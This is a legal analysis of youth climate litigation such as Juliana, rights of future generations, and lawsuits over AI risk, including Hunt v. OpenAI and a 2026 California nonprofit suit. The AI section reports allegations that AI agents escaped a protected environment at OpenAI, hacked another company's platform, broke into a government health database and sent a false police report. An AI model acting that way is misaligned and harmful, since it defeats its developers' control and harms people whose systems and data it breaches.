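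Judge Aiken's reading of *PPL Montana* is plausible, but two rulings about who may own a stretch of shoreline are weak support for a duty to control ocean chemistry. She also had to explain why private citizens could enforce the trust in federal court, and she did so by treating the claim as another form of substantive due process. The public trust claim therefore had the weaknesses of the due process claim as well as its own.

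In their law review article *No Ordinary Lawsuit*, Wood and her colleague Michael Blumm welcomed the ruling as a "remarkable decision." The ruling had legal force only until it was reversed in 2020.

### Staton's argument from the nation's survival

In her dissent from the Ninth Circuit decision, Judge Staton added her own theory, which she called the perpetuity principle. She argued that the Constitution "does not condone the Nation's willful destruction".

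No clause of the Constitution states this principle, so Staton inferred it from the document's purpose and structure. The Preamble promises the blessings of liberty to "our Posterity", and the president swears to preserve the Constitution. When the southern states seceded, Lincoln argued that the Union was perpetual because no government provides for its own termination. Staton reasoned that the same argument must apply to the nation's physical destruction. She compared the principle to the right to vote, which courts protect partly because other rights depend on it. Rights such as freedom of speech likewise have little value without a functioning country.

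She would have applied the principle only to an existential threat to the country that had a point of no return and that the government had at least partly caused. She said it was not an environmental right, and she would have left ordinary pollution policy to elected officials, even though pollution kills tens of thousands of Americans a year.

Besides objecting on standing, the Ninth Circuit majority complained that Staton offered no way to measure how much climate change would amount to destroying the republic. It also noted that courts had traditionally declined to enforce a general guarantee against conduct that might threaten the Union, such as nuclear proliferation.

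Staton replied that courts enforce other principles that the Constitution only implies, such as the rule that a state cannot be sued in another state's courts without its consent. She added that private people may rely on structural principles when the government harms them. This is a good answer to the objection that the Constitution does not state her principle, but the word "willful" is harder to defend. Federal officials were reckless to promote burning fossil fuels when they knew it was dangerous, but their aim was to supply cheap energy. Staton's theory works only if knowingly running the risk counts as willing the result.

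Her theory also handles future generations better than naming them as plaintiffs does. Living people could enforce the principle because they are already being harmed, and later generations would benefit without a court having to decide whether the unborn have rights.

The majority assumed that the right to a livable climate exists, though it observed that "reasonable jurists can disagree" about it. It called that right the plaintiffs' "sole claim" and never ruled separately on the state-created danger and public trust theories. It also left open whether Future Generations could sue.

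### Three courts that went further

Courts in the Philippines, Germany and Montana have ruled for young plaintiffs on similar questions. Each court could rely on constitutional text about the environment, which the *Juliana* plaintiffs lacked.

Advocates for future generations cite the Philippine case, *Oposa v. Factoran*, more than any other. A group of children sued through their parents to cancel the country's logging licenses, saying they represented their own generation and generations yet unborn. The 1987 constitution requires the state to protect "the right of the people to a balanced and healthful ecology". In 1993 the Supreme Court held that the children could sue for themselves and for succeeding generations, based on what it called intergenerational responsibility. Aiken quoted the decision twice in 2016, including its warning that later generations might inherit "nothing but parched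 earth incapable of sustaining life."

*Oposa* comes closest to treating future people as holders of rights, because the court spoke of protecting the same right for generations to come. But the children could have sued for themselves alone, so the case would probably have come out the same way without the claim for the unborn. The order was also modest, since it revived a suit that a trial judge had dismissed and allowed the children to add the logging companies as defendants, but did not cancel any licenses.

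In *Neubauer v. Germany* (2021), young people and others challenged a German climate law that set national emissions targets only up to 2030. Article 20a of the German constitution requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life, "mindful also of its responsibility towards future generations". The German Constitutional Court held that this article creates a duty, but said that unborn people do not themselves have fundamental rights.

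The complainants won on the basis of their own rights. If Germany used up most of its remaining carbon budget by 2030, the cuts needed afterwards would be so steep that they would restrict almost every kind of freedom, and the complainants would be alive to face those restrictions. The court gave the legislature until the end of 2022 to set out how emissions would fall after 2030. The legislature did so within months and also moved the target date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. Because the judges did not choose the new date, they avoided much of the problem that defeated *Juliana*.

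*Held v. Montana* is the nearest comparison, because Our Children's Trust brought both cases in American courts. Sixteen young Montanans sued their state in 2020. The Montana constitution lists a right to "a clean and healthful environment" and requires the state to maintain that environment "for present and future generations". Judge Kathy Seeley held a trial in June 2023 and ruled for the plaintiffs that August. The Montana Supreme Court affirmed her decision six to one in December 2024.

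In *Held v. Montana*, the right belonged to the living plaintiffs, while the state's duty extended to people not yet born. Judge Seeley struck down a law that stopped state agencies from considering greenhouse gases in environmental reviews of projects, and barred the state from relying on that law. Before trial, she had dismissed the request for a remedial plan. Agencies therefore may not ignore emissions, but they can still approve a coal mine after considering them.

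### Do future people need rights?

The meaning of "generations" is quite uncertain in all these cases. Aoife Nolan, a human rights scholar, argued in *Children and Future Generations Rights before the Courts* (2024) that litigants and judges often leave "children" and "future generations" undefined and treat the two groups as one. In *Juliana*, James Hansen sued as guardian for Future Generations. A baby born a week after the complaint was filed belonged to that group on the day of filing, but was soon a living child with a different guardian. Children's interests can also conflict with those of later people, for instance over how much to spend now on protection that will bring benefits in 200 years.

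Pinto e Netto (2026) argues against rights for future people. The usual argument for that position is that a right needs a holder, and people who do not exist cannot hold anything. Another difficulty is that large policies change who is born. If a country had abandoned oil in 1970, its jobs, cities and marriages would have been different, and so different people would have been born. People born under the worse policy cannot easily claim that it wronged them, because they would not have existed without it.

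The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the classic reply to the first point in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* (1974). Someone who buries a time bomb under a school violates the rights of the children it kills, even if none of them had been born when it was buried. This seems right, but it works only if the victims eventually exist, so it does not establish rights for people whom extinction would prevent from being born.

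Katalin Sulyok offers a way to protect future generations that depends less on settling this question. In *Transforming the Rule of Law in Environmental and Climate Litigation* (2024), she argued that the rule of law should prohibit treating them arbitrarily. A court could then ask whether a government had considered them and had defensible reasons for its actions, much as courts already review other uses of public power.

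A duty of this kind has been enough in practice. *Neubauer* and *Held* led to firmer orders than *Oposa* did, though neither decided that unborn people can sue. But a living person still has to bring the case and show an injury of their own. That requirement is not much of an obstacle when a catastrophe threatens people now living, but it would be a serious one in a case about a waste dump that will start to leak in 500 years.

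## What happens when the same arguments are made about AI

Some people watching *Juliana* were more interested in the plaintiff called Future Generations than in the climate. In January 2018 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his AI forecasts, asked about the case on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want their money and careers to do as much good as possible. In his post, *Ongoing lawsuit naming "future generations" as plaintiffs* (kokotajlod, 2018), he suggested that anyone concerned about the long-term future should want the case to set a good precedent.

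One commenter agreed that it would be "a pretty big deal" if a court recognized the claims of future generations. Another warned that lawyers often name such parties for publicity, even when there is "basically no chance" that a court will accept them. The second commenter was closer to right. As another commenter pointed out in 2024, one plaintiff with standing is generally enough, so naming Future Generations had little downside for the plaintiffs and did not settle whether future generations can sue.

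Many people in Kokotajlo's circle worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and think advanced AI is its largest source. A few of them are lawyers. John Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, interviewed 53 of these lawyers and their allies for *Existential Advocacy* (2024). He also spent five months observing the Legal Priorities Project, which Harvard law students and a visiting professor founded in 2020. He came to share many of its members' views and took part in their strategy discussions, so he is a sympathetic observer.

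His interviewees were considering how to create enforceable legal rights for future generations through national constitutions, judge-made law or treaties. But they repeatedly cautioned that these rights might change very little in practice. They also discussed narrower suits, such as one to stop an AI company from releasing a risky product. The Legal Priorities Project set up a litigation team during the study, then shifted it toward advising on legislation and regulation.

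Bliss contrasted *Juliana* with climate rulings in Germany and the Netherlands. One of the Dutch cases is especially relevant to AI because the defendant was a private company. In 2021 a court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its emissions, relying on a general duty of care that it interpreted in light of human rights. An appeals court threw out the emissions target in 2024, though it accepted that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions. The American Constitution mostly restrains governments, so someone suing an AI company in the United States has to rely on some other law.

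### Hunt v. OpenAI

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate in Hawaii, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in May 2025 after failing to get safety legislation introduced in his state. Representing himself, he asked a federal court to keep the company's products out of Hawaii until OpenAI could show that it had comprehensive safety measures. His claims all came from state law and included public nuisance, defective design and breach of the public trust. A federal court can hear a state-law dispute between parties from different states, but the plaintiff must still meet the federal requirements for standing.

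OpenAI argued that regulating AI was a political question for Congress and the president. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, Hunt replied that he was not comfortable leaving such decisions to "this president or this Congress". On 17 September 2025, Judge Jill Otake of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the complaint in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* for lack of standing, so she did not need to choose between these positions.

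Hunt failed first on injury in fact. A plaintiff who wants an injunction against future harm must show that the harm is "certainly impending", and Otake quoted eight passages from his complaint that depended on words such as "could", "may" and "potential". Hunt alleged that professional jobs could disappear, that tourism faced potential disruption, and that AI systems might misrepresent Hawaiian culture. Otake found these allegations too speculative and vague.

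She also found that none of the harm Hunt alleged was personal to him. He said that his expertise and years of advocacy set him apart, but federal courts do not accept expertise as an injury. One of her precedents was *Johnson v. Weinberger* (1988), in which the Ninth Circuit rejected a computer specialist's suit against the defense secretary over the danger of launching nuclear missiles on a computer's warning.

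At one point Otake faulted Hunt for not showing that AI would affect him differently from other residents. That standard is stricter than the one in *Juliana*, which would have let Hunt rely on losing his job even if all his neighbors had lost theirs. The main flaw in his complaint was that it described no harm that had happened to him or was about to. The *Juliana* plaintiffs had shown such harm because Levi D. had already had to leave his house.

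Hunt also failed to show redressability. OpenAI pointed out that other companies offered similar AI systems and could keep operating in Hawaii whatever happened to ChatGPT. Hunt answered that OpenAI dominated the market, and cited *Massachusetts v. EPA* for the idea that an order against a major contributor is enough. Otake distinguished that case, as the Ninth Circuit had in 2020, because Hunt was not exercising a procedural right that Congress had granted.

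That answer is incomplete because, as Judge Staton pointed out in her *Juliana* dissent, the Supreme Court had also accepted that a partial reduction in harm counts. But Hunt's request was weaker than the one in *Massachusetts*. Foreign drivers do not automatically burn the fuel that cleaner American cars save, whereas if ChatGPT disappeared from Honolulu, its users could switch to a rival the same day. An order confined to Hawaii would also do nothing to prevent a company from losing control of a powerful system running in California.

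Otake gave Hunt until 8 October to amend all his claims except the one based on the public trust. Hawaii's constitution places the public trust duty on "the State and its political subdivisions", and OpenAI is neither. Hunt said that government offices in Hawaii used OpenAI's products, but he had not sued any government office.

She also quoted *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024), in which a federal judge in California had dismissed a complaint that raised AI's dangers to humanity. That judge accepted that AI might raise grave concerns, but told the plaintiffs that they were in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting." *Cousart* was mainly a dispute about the use of personal data to train models, so it offers little evidence of how a judge would treat a well-prepared suit over catastrophic risk. It does suggest that adding warnings of catastrophe to an ordinary claim will not help the claim.

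Hunt's case continued for at least a few weeks. *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (Mealey's, 2025), a legal news item that does not name the plaintiff but fits the case, reported an amended complaint and a request for an immediate ban. OpenAI replied that the alleged harms still lay in the future and that barring one company would not cure them, according to *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (Mealey's, 2025). Public reports do not make clear how this second attempt ended.

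### The California suit, and why state courts are different

Hunt might have had an easier time in state court, because Article III limits only the federal courts. State courts get their power from state constitutions, and each state decides who may sue in its courts. Hunt had argued that Hawaii's courts accept technical expertise and long involvement in an issue as grounds for standing. Otake did not dispute this, but said the federal requirements were "stricter".

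On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco Superior Court, a state trial court. The plaintiffs, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, relied on California's Unfair Competition Law, a consumer-protection statute that forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. One of their lawyers, Matthew Platkin, is a former attorney general of New Jersey.

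The statute has its own standing rule, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. In 2023 the California Supreme Court applied this rule to organizations in a case that a doctors' association had brought against the insurer Aetna. An organization can sue if it spends money responding to unfair competition that threatens its existing mission, according to *California Medical Association v. Aetna Healthcare of California Inc* (2023), a summary by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that had argued for a narrower rule. The cost of the lawsuit itself does not count.

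The nonprofits could therefore get into court without showing that a catastrophe was imminent. They could show, for example, that they had diverted staff from other work to deal with the effects of the most capable AI systems. A federal court would probably not accept that argument, because the U.S. Supreme Court held in 2024 that an organization cannot "spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against what it opposes. If the companies moved the case to federal court and the nonprofits lacked standing there, the federal judge would ordinarily have to send it back to state court.

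Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* also lists things that have already gone wrong, which Hunt's did not. It opens with an incident from July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks as well as answering questions, escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI took days to discover this. The nonprofits say other agents got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

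They then quote the companies' leaders. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Two days before the suit, Anthropic warned prospective investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover.

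The *Juliana* plaintiffs similarly used old federal reports to show that the defendant knew of the danger. The statements about AI are more recent and more alarming, but they are estimates by executives, and a judge could accept that the executives are sincere without accepting that their estimates are right. The break-ins are better evidence because they show that companies have already lost control of their systems, though the harm so far is far less than extinction.

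The nonprofits argue that the companies' conduct amounts to a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as health or safety. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or far exceeds human abilities
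- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The California nonprofits want a court order barring the companies from developing or deploying more capable AI systems, and from letting AI conduct or direct research into such systems on its own, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

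A judge could easily forbid a company from letting its AI agents break into other people's computers, since that is already a crime. An order against "more capable" systems would be much harder to apply. A new model may be better at chemistry and worse at writing, and a company may improve an old model without training a new one. The judge would have to decide which changes count, and keep deciding as the technology develops. California appeals courts have held that judges may refuse an injunction under this statute when it would involve them in complex economic policy. So even if the nonprofits have standing, a judge in San Francisco could have the same concern about supervising an order that the Ninth Circuit had about supervising a climate plan.

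Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

State governments have also sued, and it is easiest for them because an attorney general enforcing a state's consumer laws in its own courts does not have to show a personal injury. Florida's attorney general filed a *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI and Altman in June, accusing the company of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and harming children. Three months later the state asked the court to bar OpenAI from developing any new model until it accepts outside oversight. The judge had not ruled by mid-November. Eight more states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves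 or others. Claims Journal reported that these states want financial penalties and an order barring self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure the models are aligned with human values.

After Florida's request, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The company did not say the lawsuit was the reason, so the suit may not have caused the pause. The states also face a mismatch between the harm and the remedy, because a judge could find that OpenAI misled parents about a chatbot and order it to stop without restricting the training of its next model.

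Meanwhile, other plaintiffs are suing because the companies might slow down. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users from California and Florida are suing Google, SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic, arguing that the companies broke competition law when they publicly agreed to slow down together. A company that slows down under a court order faces less antitrust risk than one that agrees to do so with its rivals, so the nonprofits' request could also give the companies legal cover, which the nonprofits may not have intended.

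### A worked example: suing the government over AI training

These suits are not true counterparts to *Juliana*, because they target companies rather than the federal government. The closest counterpart would be a constitutional suit against the United States for allowing companies to train frontier AI. This report's assessment of that hypothetical suit is its own analysis, not a court holding.

Suppose two plaintiffs sue the federal government over AI. Ben is 15 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 40. Ana is a nurse whose medical records an AI agent exposed when it broke into a clinic's computers. They ask a federal court to declare that the government is violating their right to due process, and to order it to stop any AI training run above a certain size until the developer shows that the system is safe.

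Ben would probably fail at the first step, even though his injury would be the worst imaginable. Hunt lost because his harms were only possible, and so is Ben's. The Supreme Court sometimes accepts a "substantial risk" of harm in place of certainty, and Ben could cite Amodei's 25 percent, which is certainly substantial in the ordinary sense. But Amodei was estimating the chance of a very bad future, which need not mean Ben's death, and a judge would want to know what is likely to happen to Ben, how and roughly when. This is the largest weakness in Ben's case compared with *Juliana*, where rising water had already done damage and everyone expected more.

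Ana has a real injury, but it might not entitle her to the order she wants. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court refused an injunction to a man police had choked during a traffic stop, because he could not show that they were likely to do it to him again. Ana would have to show that another break-in was likely to affect her. Frequent incidents would help, but even then the natural remedy would be tighter security around AI agents. To justify a halt to training, she would need to prove that nothing less would protect her.

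Ana and her lawyers might also want different things. Bliss's interviewees anticipated that a case about the distant future could conflict with the interests of the client who makes it possible. If the government offered Ana compensation and better protection for her records, she might sensibly accept, which would end the case.

Causation is in some respects simpler than it was in *Juliana*. Climate change has millions of sources going back to the nineteenth century, while the California nonprofits could name nearly all the leading American AI developers in one complaint. No one can trace the water in Levi D.'s house to a particular coal mine, but computer logs may show exactly whose agent entered the clinic.

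Ana and Ben would have difficulty connecting the developer's conduct to the government. In *Juliana* the government itself had leased out land for drilling and mining, but private companies train frontier models on their own computers and do not need a federal lease for each one. The Supreme Court has said that standing is "substantially more difficult" to establish when the plaintiff complains that the government failed to regulate someone else. Ana and Ben would have to identify government actions, such as funding a developer or providing land for its data centers, and show that these contributed to the danger. The 2026 ruling in *Lighthiser* suggests that the Ninth Circuit would be skeptical, since a company might well have trained the same model without federal help.

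Their suit looks most promising on redressability, but it also runs into trouble there. A limit on the size of training runs is easier to state than a national plan to remake the energy system, and an inspector could check the few data centers large enough to exceed it. A court order imposing the limit would also cover a much larger share of the problem than an American climate plan could.

Carbon dioxide does harm roughly ton by ton, so cutting some of it helps somewhat. But a single uncontrolled AI system might be enough for a catastrophe, and an American order would not bind a developer in China. Ana and Ben could borrow Staton's argument that delay is a remedy, because researchers might use the time to make the systems safer. The government would reply that a pause would hand the lead to less careful developers. Whether the order would make the plaintiffs safer at all depends partly on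 whether the government is right about that, and federal judges would be very reluctant to decide it.

A judge can order an agency to stop doing something unconstitutional, such as issuing a lease, but Ana and Ben want the government to start doing something. If Congress has not given any agency authority to ban large training runs, the judge would in effect be ordering Congress to pass a law. This is a worse problem than the one in *Juliana*, where officials could at least have wound down existing programs. A declaratory judgment would not avoid it, because officials would still lack the power to comply.

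If a court did reach the merits, a right to life would be easier to defend than a right to a stable climate. The Fifth Amendment protects life by name, and a right not to be killed by one's own government has the long history that the Supreme Court now looks for. But that right restrains what the government itself does. A complaint that the government allows companies to train AI alleges a failure to protect people from private harm, and under *DeShaney* the government generally has no duty to provide that protection.

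Ana and Ben would therefore need the state-created danger exception. They could probably show that officials knew of the risk. Bliss notes that the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires federal agencies to assess existential risk and defines it in terms of human extinction. But in the Ninth Circuit they would also have to show that the government had left them worse off than if it had not acted. They cannot meet that test if their complaint is that the government stood by while others built something dangerous.
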